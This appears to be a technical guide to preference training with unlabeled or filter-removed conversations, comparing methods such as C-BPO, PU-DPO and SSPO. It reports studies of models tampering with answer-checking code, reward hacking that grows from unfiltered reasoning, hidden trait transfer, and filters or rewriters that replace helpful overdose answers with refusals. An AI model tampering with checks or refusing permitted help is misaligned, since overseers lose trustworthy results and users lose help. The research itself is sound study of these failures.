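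On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most realistic chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AIs behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third copy. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On one chat test, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. The researchers suggest that training on descriptions of alignment failures may make it easier for a model to learn good behavior later.

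In December 2026, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

This agrees with part of *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly fixed behavior in such dilemmas. The disagreement is about how widely the better data improves behavior. Kutasov and colleagues measured this with a limited set of tests on older models, and they acknowledge that their audits could miss dangerous behavior. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. A model could therefore pass those tests and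 still fail in use, especially as developers add new kinds of agent training.

OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, so explaining the reasons for good behavior can't by itself account for the difference between the two companies' results. The later training may matter more. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic followed its documents with chat examples and, in some experiments, reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) is consistent with this, since teaching a model its behavioral specification first improved how later alignment training generalized.

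In a direct test, researchers would train separate copies of one model on plain demonstrations, demonstrations with reasons, or documents, in equal amounts, each with and without later safety training. They would train another copy on confirmed bad responses as well, a comparison that neither company's experiments included. They would then test every copy on kinds of failure discovered only after the training data was finalized. A developer can run a smaller version by leaving one kind of situation, such as every conversation that involves tools, out of the fine-tuning data and having reviewers check how the tuned model behaves in it.

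## Using unlabeled conversations in preference training

Preference optimization can use the 8,500 conversations that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves out, but it needs dispreferred responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs each one paired with a better response to the same prompt, but most logs contain only one response per prompt.

### Losses that accept single ratings

Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) in 2024, and Jung and colleagues introduced Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) in 2025. Both methods learn from single responses marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They keep DPO's reward, r, which is a constant times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen earlier copy. DPO compares the rewards of two responses, while KTO and BCO compare one reward with a reference point, δ. In Ma and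 colleagues' presentation, BCO's loss is

−log σ(r − δ) for a thumbs-up response

−log σ(δ − r) for a thumbs-down response

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. BCO averages the loss over each kind of response separately and adds the two averages, so training moves thumbs-up rewards above δ and thumbs-down rewards below it.

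KTO uses 1 − σ in place of −log σ, so a response whose reward is far on the wrong side of δ has little effect on training. This should give some protection against wrong labels. KTO sets δ to the average log-ratio of other responses in the training batch, or to zero if that average is negative. BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average thumbs-up reward and the average thumbs-down reward.

### When unlabeled responses count as thumbs-down

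If we use the unlabeled conversations in the running example as the thumbs-down examples, 53% of the pressure to make responses less likely at the start of training falls on good responses.

Uneven labeling makes this worse. In the earlier example where users labeled chats more often than factual answers, good factual answers make up 27% of the thumbs-up set but 42% of the thumbs-down set. BCO's loss is therefore lowest when these good answers get a reward below δ, where bad responses are supposed to be.

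Ma and colleagues observed this effect in a trained model. They fine-tuned a model on texts by a group of similar users, then used BCO to adapt it to one user, treating the others' texts as thumbs-down examples. The model's probabilities for the other users' texts fell significantly, even though these users wrote much like the target user.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats each of the model's own outputs as the worse response in a preference pair. Each round pairs a demonstration with the model's response to the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the demonstration. The next round uses responses from the updated model. SPIN treats a response as worse even when it is as good as the demonstration, which is the flaw Xu and Denil found in adversarial imitation learning.

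*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* includes a comparison that resembles a single round of SPIN, in which DPO trains small models to prefer a stronger model's answer to their own. This did worse than SFT alone in at least eight of twelve combinations of model and task.

### Correcting the thumbs-down side

Ma and colleagues' method, C-BPO, applies the positive-unlabeled (PU) correction for reward models to BCO. As before, G₊ is the average loss on good responses when the target is "good" (here, thumbs-up), while G₋, B₋ and U₋ are the average thumbs-down losses on good responses, bad responses and the whole population. With true labels, BCO's loss would be G₊ + B₋. Replacing the unknown B₋ with its non-negative PU estimate gives

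loss = G₊ + max(0, U₋ − α · G₋) / (1 − α)

Unlike the PU risk for reward models, this loss gives good and bad responses equal total weight whatever the value of α.

The table shows how the correction works in the running example. At the start of training, every reward equals δ, so a response's push on its own reward depends only on its label and weight. Each figure is the sum of these pushes for one group, and a positive figure means training raises that group's rewards.

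| Training signal | Labeled good (1,500) | Hidden good (4,500) | All good | Bad (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for everything | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Unlabeled counted as thumbs-down | +0.50 | −0.26 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Corrected loss, α = 0.6 | +1.06 | −0.56 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The corrected loss restores the right totals for good and bad responses, but it pushes the hidden good responses down about twice as hard as the uncorrected loss does and compensates by pushing the labeled ones up. The hidden good responses benefit only if raising the labeled ones also raises them, which requires the model to treat the two groups alike. If the labeled set contains no refusals, for example, the correction can suppress good refusals more than the uncorrected loss would.

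### Tests on personal writing

Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on writing in the style of a particular user. The positives were the user's own past texts, and the unlabeled set was an equal number of texts by other users. They started from a version of Mistral-7B already trained on each task with other people's data. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the output and the text the user actually wrote.

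| Task | Starting model | SFT | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |

KTO and BCO scored below SFT on all five tasks. On headlines and titles they also scored below the starting model, so training against other users' texts made the model worse at those tasks. C-BPO scored highest on every task. Its lead was smaller over CoPE, which constructs a worse answer for each prompt and then uses DPO, at between 0.006 and 0.020.

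The mixture assumption does not strictly hold in these experiments, because the target user wrote none of the unlabeled texts and α therefore cannot be the share of positives among them. Ma and colleagues reinterpret α as the degree to which the users' preferences overlap. They estimate it with a variant of the Elkan–Noto method, using a classifier trained to distinguish the target user's texts from everyone else's. The estimate is near 0 if the classifier separates them perfectly and near 1 if it cannot separate them at all, in which case the loss divides by almost zero.

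Ma and colleagues' results give some support to this interpretation, since a higher α worked best when the other users resembled the target user and a lower α worked best when they didn't. But the correction also gives extra weight to the user's own texts. Comparing it with a version of BCO that only increased that weight would show how much of the gain comes from the PU formula. The formula is better justified when a developer's unlabeled conversations come from the same log as the labeled ones, because the unlabeled data is then a real mixture.

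The ratio of unlabeled to labeled data also matters. Ma and colleagues found that when they used less than half of each user's history, 1.5 unlabeled texts per labeled text worked less well than equal numbers. To keep the larger set from shifting δ, they track a running average of the reward for each set and set δ to the midpoint of the two. Without this step, C-BPO could perform worse than SFT. The running example has almost six unlabeled conversations for every labeled one, so a developer should probably sample from the unlabeled pool instead of using all of it.

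### Findings missing from X-ray reports

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* applies the correction to data that really are a mixture. Models learn to write X-ray reports from doctors' reports, which leave out some findings. If a doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the report may not mention that the heart is enlarged. A report therefore in effect labels the findings it mentions as positive and leaves the rest unlabeled.

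To measure how often the original reports omitted findings, two radiologists reviewed X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The reports omitted 14 of the 32 cases of enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) that at least one of the radiologists saw, or 43.8%. The rates were 38.2% for partial lung collapse (atelectasis) and 11.3% for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). With only 32 cases, the true rate for cardiomegaly could be anywhere from about 28% to 61%. In a separate set of 500 X-rays that five radiologists had judged by majority vote, the rate was about 68% (102 of 151 cases).

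The method, PU-DPO, builds pairs of reports that differ in one finding:

1. The policy writes a report for an X-ray.
2. A separate language model revises it to agree with the doctor's report.
3. The same model makes two versions, one that mentions a specific finding, such as a small effusion on the left side, and one that does not.
4. If the doctor's report mentions the finding, the pair is a labeled positive. Otherwise it is unlabeled.

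Let z be the reward of the version with the finding minus the reward of the version without it. DPO's loss is −log σ(z) when the finding is present and −log σ(−z) when it is absent, so the policy acts as a classifier for that finding. PU-DPO uses these two losses in the non-negative PU risk from reward model training. Each finding needs its own α, the share of hidden positives among X-rays without a mention of that finding. Estimates of α from Best-Bin Estimation (BBE) ranged from 9% to 17%, depending on the finding and the dataset.

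In a controlled test, the researchers used a set of X-rays with confirmed findings, half of them positive, and deleted a random share of the positive mentions. Because the deletions were random, SCAR held. The researchers also gave PU-DPO the correct α of 0.5. The table shows sensitivity, the share of true findings that the trained model reported.

| Mentions deleted | Effusion, DPO | Effusion, PU-DPO | Cardiomegaly, DPO | Cardiomegaly, PU-DPO |
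|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

PU-DPO's sensitivity for effusion stayed at about 0.76 as omissions increased, and it correctly reported no effusion in 94% to 95% of X-rays without one. For cardiomegaly, the correction lowered accuracy somewhat on healthy X-rays. With 30% of mentions deleted, PU-DPO was correct on about 87% of these X-rays, compared with about 91% for DPO.

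The researchers also tried Dr-DPO, a method for noisy preferences that reduces the influence of pairs with unusually high loss. With Dr-DPO, sensitivity for effusion fell to 0.63 at the highest omission rate. The method does not use α, and a model that has learned to omit findings will not have unusually high loss on the pairs it learned this from.

Models trained to imitate real reports learned the doctors' omissions. SFT on CheXpert reports lowered the sensitivity of MedGemma, a Google medical model, from 82% to 66% across the three findings. PU-DPO raised it to 85%, compared with 83% for DPO. Across three models, two hospital datasets and three findings, PU-DPO had a higher F1 score (which penalizes both missed findings and false alarms) than DPO in 17 of 18 cases and tied in the other. These tests used only findings that the reports explicitly confirmed or ruled out, so they do not show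 whether PU-DPO recovers omitted ones.

### Where the correction did not help

The researchers tested recovery of omitted findings on the 500 X-rays that five radiologists had judged. PU-DPO reported more of the omitted cases of atelectasis than DPO did, but was no better for cardiomegaly.

A test of SCAR may explain this. Because the radiologists had identified the hidden positives, the researchers could compare them with the labeled ones. They turned each X-ray into an embedding and measured the distance between the two groups with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. They shuffled the X-rays between the groups 5,000 times to see how often chance produced a distance at least as large.

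| Finding | Labeled cases | Hidden cases | Chance of so large a distance under SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 46 | 102 | 1.6% |
| Atelectasis | 73 | 80 | 97.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 80 | 20 | 94.0% |

The test rejects SCAR for cardiomegaly. The correction had helped with cardiomegaly in the controlled experiment, where deletions were random, so the SCAR violation is a plausible cause of the failure. The push table suggests how this could happen. If doctors mention only the obvious enlarged hearts, PU-DPO strongly raises the probability of reporting obvious cases while still lowering it for subtle ones. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single finding and a small test set. The result for effusion is even weaker, because a test with 20 hidden cases would miss many real differences.

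Some of the positive labels may also have been wrong. A radiologist checked 20 pairs built from explicitly mentioned findings and judged the preferred report clinically correct in only 14. The mistakes came mainly from doctors' reports that expressed too much certainty, perhaps because the doctors had seen other views of the chest.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* gives conflicting advice about errors in α. The discussion of the real data calls an underestimate the safe choice, while the appendix recommends erring on the high side. The appendix bases this on the controlled effusion test with 20% of mentions deleted:

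| Method | Sensitivity | Accuracy on X-rays without effusion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.4 (too low) | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.5 (correct) | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.6 (too high) | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The formula helps to reconcile the two recommendations. If α equals the labeled share of the data, PU-DPO's loss is the same as counting every unlabeled case as negative. Here that share was 0.4, because half the cases were positive and a fifth of those had lost their mention. This would explain why PU-DPO with α = 0.4 performed just like DPO. Underestimating α is therefore safer in that it loses the benefit of the correction but adds no false alarms, as long as α is at least the labeled share (0.15 in the running example). Overestimating α uncovers more hidden positives but also produces more false alarms.

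A chatbot developer could use the same kind of pair when expert answers sometimes leave out something useful. If pharmacists mention a drug interaction in only some answers, an editing model could produce versions with and without the warning. Each label then covers one statement instead of a whole conversation, which makes α easier to audit.

### Ranking samples against one good answer

A developer with no usable log can have the policy generate unlabeled responses. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* does this for small models that companies run on their own hardware, using one answer per prompt from a stronger model (the anchor) as the positive. After SFT on the stronger model's answers, training continues as follows:

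1. The small model writes several answers of its own and scores each from 0 to 1, using the anchor as a reference.
2. It also scores the anchor against itself, and subtracts that score from the others.
3. A formula turns the differences into target shares that add up to one, with larger shares for higher scores.
4. Training moves the small model's relative probabilities for its answers toward these shares, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

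If the anchor scores 1.0 and three samples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the samples' target probabilities are about 49%, 33% and 18% at the paper's temperature of 1.2 (with the formula's other parameter set to 1). Even the worst sample gets some probability, so a good answer that the small model scores too low is not treated as an outright negative. The method uses neither α nor the PU risk.

The researchers compared several kinds of training on two writing tasks, two kinds of math problem and two tasks about images, with two small models per task. Another language model judged each answer against one from GPT-4o. The table shows the win rates averaged over the twelve combinations of task and model.

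| Training after the initial SFT | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| More SFT on the stronger model's answers | 36% |
| DPO, stronger model's answer preferred to the small model's | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning on the small model's scores, with the anchor | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning on the small model's scores, without an anchor | 48% |
| DPO on the small model's own answers, ranked using the anchor | 50% |
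| Full method | 53% |

The full method beat the initial SFT model in all twelve combinations, but these results do not establish that the anchor makes the small model a better judge. Training on scores given without an anchor achieved more than half of the total gain, while standard reinforcement learning with the anchor achieved little. The two used different algorithms, so comparing them does not isolate the anchor's effect. The most useful additional test would be the full method without the anchor.

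The small model may also be unable to recognize an answer that is better than the anchor. In the paper's example, the anchor gets a perfect score when compared with itself, so no sample can score higher. If the anchor contains a mistake, a correct sample will probably lose points for disagreeing with it. The paper's theorems guarantee only that the target shares follow the small model's ranking, whether or not that ranking is right. The researchers acknowledge that self-evaluation may be unreliable when the small model is weak or the task needs fine judgment. A developer can check the small model's ranking by comparing it with reviewers' ranking of a few hundred samples, including some that are better than the anchor.

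### Learning a threshold from labeled pairs

A small set of labeled pairs makes another approach possible. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, combine such pairs with a larger set of single answers. Their method, SSPO, uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward and works as follows:

1. Compute the rewards of the preferred and dispreferred answers in the labeled pairs, and estimate the distribution of each.
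2. Find the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of these answers.
3. Mark each single answer as a winner if its reward exceeds the threshold and as a loser otherwise.
4. Train on both sets, updating the threshold along the way. At first all the weight is on the labeled pairs, and it gradually shifts toward the single answers.

The main experiment used 611 labeled pairs (1% of the public UltraFeedback dataset) and 20,785 single answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, SSPO with Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7%. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. The advantage over competitors with more data did not hold for every measure or model. SSPO was slightly behind on Mistral's unadjusted win rate (18.1% against 18.7%), and with Llama 3 8B, its 15.0% was below the 16.7% that KTO reached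 with the larger set. The conference version by Lee and colleagues accordingly claims the advantage over competitors with more data for Mistral.

Several of the competing methods trained only on the pairs, so part of SSPO's lead may come from training on 20,785 more answers, regardless of how it labeled them. In one example, the SSPO model's instructions for sewing on a button followed the detailed layout of a similar unpaired answer. SFT on the unpaired answers might also have taught the model that layout.

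SSPO also assumes a share of winners among the single answers, but uses it only to weight the two groups, while the threshold decides which answers count as good. This may be why an incorrect share reduced performance only to a limited extent. With the larger set of pairs, Mistral's length-adjusted win rate was 30.0% at an assumed share of 0.5 and about 26% at 0.1 or 0.9.

The main danger is that the policy reinforces its own mistakes. Its reward is the probability it assigns to an answer, so a fluent but false answer can pass the threshold, be labeled as preferred and become more probable. The labeled pairs can counteract this only for mistakes like those they contain, and their influence declines during training. Auditing answers near the threshold would show how often the policy mislabels them.

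Labeling the pairs is extra work for a developer with only positive labels. Lee and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 10 minutes per expert comparison, so 611 pairs would take roughly 50 to 100 hours. The developer could reduce this work by generating a second answer to some of the 1,500 prompts that already have a good one and asking reviewers whether the new answer is worse.

### Comparing the methods

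| Method | What it assumes about unlabeled responses | What the developer needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO or BCO with unlabeled responses as thumbs-down | All are bad | Nothing more | Pushes down good behavior, especially kinds that users seldom label |
| SPIN | All of the model's own outputs are worse than the demonstrations | Nothing more, but needs demonstrations | Penalizes good outputs and rewards copying the demonstrations' style |
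| C-BPO | They are a mixture, and the hidden good ones resemble the labeled ones | α, or an estimate of overlap | Suppresses good responses unlike the labeled ones; unstable when α is near 1 |
| PU-DPO | Within each finding, the unmentioned positives resemble the mentioned ones | α for each finding, and how to edit it in or out | Does not recover omissions that differ from the mentioned cases; too high an α adds false findings |
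| PU distillation | The model's samples vary in quality, and the model can rank them | One good answer per prompt | Repeats the anchor's mistakes and may mark down better answers |
| SSPO | A reward threshold learned from labeled pairs separates good from bad | Some labeled pairs, and a rough share of good answers | Reinforces fluent mistakes that pass the threshold |

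## What to do with conversations a filter removed

Suppose the developer in the running example filters the whole log before training. The filter could be a classifier, a set of rules or another language model. It removes 90% of the bad conversations and 10% of the good ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 600 | 3,600 | 4,200 |
| Kept | 5,400 | 400 | 5,800 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

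A conversation that nobody has judged has a 40% chance of being bad, but one that the filter removed has about an 86% chance. Removal is therefore much stronger evidence of bad behavior than a missing thumbs-up, although about 14% of the removed conversations are good and about 7% of the kept ones are bad.

### How often the filter is wrong

The strength of this evidence depends on what share of all conversations are bad. If the model improves until only 2% of its conversations are bad, the same filter will remove 180 bad ones and 980 good ones, so 84% of what it removes will be good. A developer who keeps an old filter for a better model can therefore discard mostly good data.

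The existing labels offer a cheap check. If SCAR holds and users gave their labels before the filter ran, the filter will remove about 150 of the 1,500 labeled conversations, which shows that it wrongly removes 10% of the good ones. It removes 42% of the whole log, so with α = 0.6,

0.42 = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (share of bad conversations removed)

and the unknown share is 0.90.

Labels can show roughly how much good data the filter has removed, but they give little information about how many failures it has missed. The earlier audit of 200 conversations put α between 0.54 and 0.66. Over that range, the estimated good share of the removed conversations only varies from 13% to 16%, but the estimated share of bad conversations that the filter catches rises from 80% at the lowest α to an impossible 104% at the highest. Labels are also misleading if the filter tends to remove the kinds of good conversation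 that users seldom label, such as refusals.

A filter's own records can't show which of the removed conversations were good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows a similar limit in reinforcement learning where an automatic checker supplies the reward. Even a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, does not reveal which accepted answers were wrong, because different sets of correct answers are compatible with the same record. The developer therefore needs judgments from outside the filter, which can come from reviewing a random sample of the removed conversations. A sample of 200 would contain about 29 good ones, and the developer could use it to estimate the share of good conversations among all those removed, with a margin of error of five percentage points.

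### When the mistakes fall on one topic

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 conversations are about drug overdoses and 500 of those are good, but the filter tends to remove conversations that name drugs.

| | Good ones removed | Bad ones removed | Good share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose questions | 400 of 500 | 90 of 100 | 82% |
| Everything else | 200 of 5,500 | 3,510 of 3,900 | 5% |

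The filter still removes 10% of good conversations and 90% of bad ones overall. But overdose questions fall from 8.3% of the good conversations to 1.9%, and a removed conversation about an overdose is now probably good. A model trained on the remaining conversations would have few examples of how to help in an emergency, and one trained to avoid the removed conversations would learn not to help. If a filter mistook a dialect for rudeness, either kind of training would similarly make the model worse at helping people who speak it.

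Text filters react to topics. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) scored web pages for safety and rewrote the ones that might be unsafe. One of its examples is an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which documents racist violence without endorsing it. The paper used the higher of two classifiers' scores for each page, which catches more unsafe text but produces more false alarms. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) deliberately removed a topic, using a blocklist that targeted general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

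Neither paper measures how false removals vary by topic or dialect, so a developer has to check this in their own log. In the overdose example, about 23 of 200 randomly chosen removals would concern overdoses, enough for reviewers to notice the problem if they record each conversation's topic.

### Discarding

The simplest option is to drop the 4,200 removed conversations and fine-tune on the rest. The filter's selection then adds to the bias from imitating only labeled data, and 400 bad conversations remain in the training set. A weak filter may achieve little, as Meta found when it tried to clean its heart-reaction data.

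A few missed failures can matter. *Countdown-Code* is a test environment in which a model can either solve a math puzzle or tamper with the code that checks its answer. Models could learn to tamper when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained tampering. The failure rate in the running example is higher, at 7%, but its 400 failures are probably of many kinds, and a model may learn less from varied mistakes than from one repeated trick.

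Even with a perfect filter, fine-tuning may make a model behave worse. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote code for problems that each came with one incorrect test, so it could pass every test only by writing a special case for the incorrect one. With a system prompt that encouraged this kind of cheating, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, as judged by a language model and then checked by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them without that prompt. The model then cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning.

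The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. In 32% of the training examples, the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. The filter checked only whether the final code was honest, so this reasoning stayed in. Cheating fell when the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data, presumably because the prompt then explained the reasoning.

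This result comes from 146 examples of one coding task, and the researchers don't think it explains cheating in leading models. The same data lowered cheating in GPT-4.1, which cheated often before this training, but data that kept the prompt lowered it more. Training on the code without the reasoning would show whether the reasoning is responsible. For now, a developer who uses a special prompt to generate examples should be wary of deleting that prompt before training, even if every answer passes the filter.

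In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out every output that contained anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining outputs sometimes came to prefer cats too.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest when this set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the prompt from its training, and in 0.9% with a different one. However, the original study found the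 effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Hidden signals of this kind are therefore a weak reason to distrust ordinary filtered conversations. Visible reasoning that the filter never checked is a more practical concern.

### What a model loses without bad examples

A model that never sees bad behavior may be worse at recognizing it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed the most toxic 9% of a large public text collection before pretraining. The resulting model's tendency to write toxic text fell by about 18%, averaged over three measures, and its ability to identify toxic text fell by only about 1%.

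In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad data could make later alignment easier. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activations away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on the ToxiGen benchmark.

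| Pretraining data | No treatment | Prompt asking for respectful text | Weak steering | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic before treatment, but less toxic after each of the treatments. To explain this, Li and colleagues argue that a concept that is rare in the training data shares its internal direction with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs them too. More examples would give the concept a more distinct direction. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the models trained with 4chan data.

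The benefit has limits. When more than 10% of the training data was 4chan text, toxicity rose again even with steering, and strong steering noticeably damaged the model's general ability to predict text. A wrong dose is also harder to recognize from wording than toxicity is, so adding wrong doses to the training data may not give a model a clear concept to suppress.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

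Two pretraining experiments compare filtering with adding good material, and they disagree about whether filtering helps at all.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After safety training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless math problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

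| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, and the researchers say this is because it never saw unsafe patterns. Each later row of the table adds to the one before, so the table doesn't show what any addition would achieve by itself.

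Tice and colleagues trained larger models (6.9 billion parameters) and gave them questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The training data for some of these models included millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced similar choices. The researchers wrote no documents for a second group of questions.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
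|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Here filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as only adding examples. The difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. Even when told to behave well in a system prompt, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples.

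The two teams removed different text and measured different abilities. A model has to recognize that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so removing all unsafe text takes away examples it needs. Choosing the aligned action in a question about AI mainly requires the model not to copy fictional machines, so removing stories about them does little harm. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a single experiment.

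Both sets of results favor adding good examples over removal alone. The size of the advantage in ordinary use is less certain, because multiple-choice answers are an indirect measure and OpenAI found no significant difference in its similar experiment, described earlier, once its models acted as agents.

### Tagging

The developer can mark the removed conversations and train on everything instead of discarding them. Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked pretraining text this way, using scores for how well it matched human preferences. Models of around 100 million parameters produced less toxic output with this method than with fine-tuning after pretraining.

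In the running example, every conversation would carry a "kept" or "removed" tag, and the deployed model would always generate responses under the "kept" tag. With unlimited data, this gives the same result as fine-tuning only on the kept conversations, 7% of which are bad. Tagging helps when data is limited, because the model can learn language, facts and the range of users' questions from all 10,000 conversations while using the tag to learn which responses to reproduce. The 600 good conversations wrongly tagged "removed" do less harm than they would as negative examples, because training never directly lowers their probability.

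Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text during pretraining. Partway through a response, the trained model could estimate how likely the marker was to come next. Their search method considers several continuations at each step and drops the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. Together with the rewritten text, refusals and articles, tagging reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%. Compliance was about 30% when the marker was added only during fine-tuning, so a developer who starts from another developer's pretrained model should expect a smaller benefit.

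Other results are mixed. Li and colleagues compared their method with two simpler kinds of tag, a numerical toxicity rating and a sentence labeling the text as toxic or not. Models trained with these tags had toxicity scores of 22 and 19 on ToxiGen, against 41 for a model trained on clean data without tags. On a second benchmark they scored 28 and 30, hardly better than the untagged model's 31.

Tagging also leaves the model able to behave badly. If users can insert the "removed" tag themselves, they can ask for the responses the filter was meant to exclude. The developer should reserve the tag so that users' text can't produce it.

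### Rewriting

A removed conversation still contains a useful prompt. The prompts in the 3,600 bad conversations show where the model fails, and fine-tuning on good conversations tends to leave them out. The developer can have a person or a stronger model write a new response to each.

How to rewrite a page depends on how harmful it is. Maini and colleagues had a language model rephrase mildly and moderately unsafe pages as explanations with context. The page about the lynching postcard became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and its history to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into requests that an assistant refuses with reasons, then rewrote those refusals as educational articles.

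A filter's mistakes do less harm with rewriting than with the other options. If the filter wrongly removed a good answer, a competent rewrite replaces it with another good answer. The risk is that the rewriter shares the filter's bias. If it refused every question about overdoses, it would replace 400 helpful answers with refusals, and the policy would be trained on those refusals as examples of good behavior.

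Maini and colleagues mention modest losses in helpfulness from excessive refusals in their introduction, but they found no such loss when they tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that scores below the original, which protects good answers as long as the scoring model can recognize them. Reviewers should also compare a sample of rewrites with the originals, especially on topics where the filter makes many mistakes.

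### Penalizing

Removed conversations are much better negative examples than unlabeled ones. If the developer uses all 4,200 as dispreferred responses, 14% of the initial pressure falls on good behavior, compared with 53% for the unlabeled pool. Among the removed conversations about overdoses, however, that share is 82%.

The PU correction from preference training could in principle subtract the 600 good conversations, but it assumes that they resemble the labeled good ones. That is probably false, because a filter's false alarms are the good conversations that look most like bad ones.

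Simply lowering the probability of bad responses works poorly. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, using about 14,000 responses that people had labeled as harmful. Their method, D²O, gives the model something to move toward as well. For each prompt, the model writes 11 responses under instructions to behave ethically, and the loss is

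−log σ(average reward of the model's own responses − reward of the harmful response)

where the reward is the same log-ratio as in DPO. Because the loss uses the average, one poor response among the 11 has little influence.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Lower the probability of harmful responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
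| DPO on human-labeled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D²O without its own responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D²O without the ethical instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

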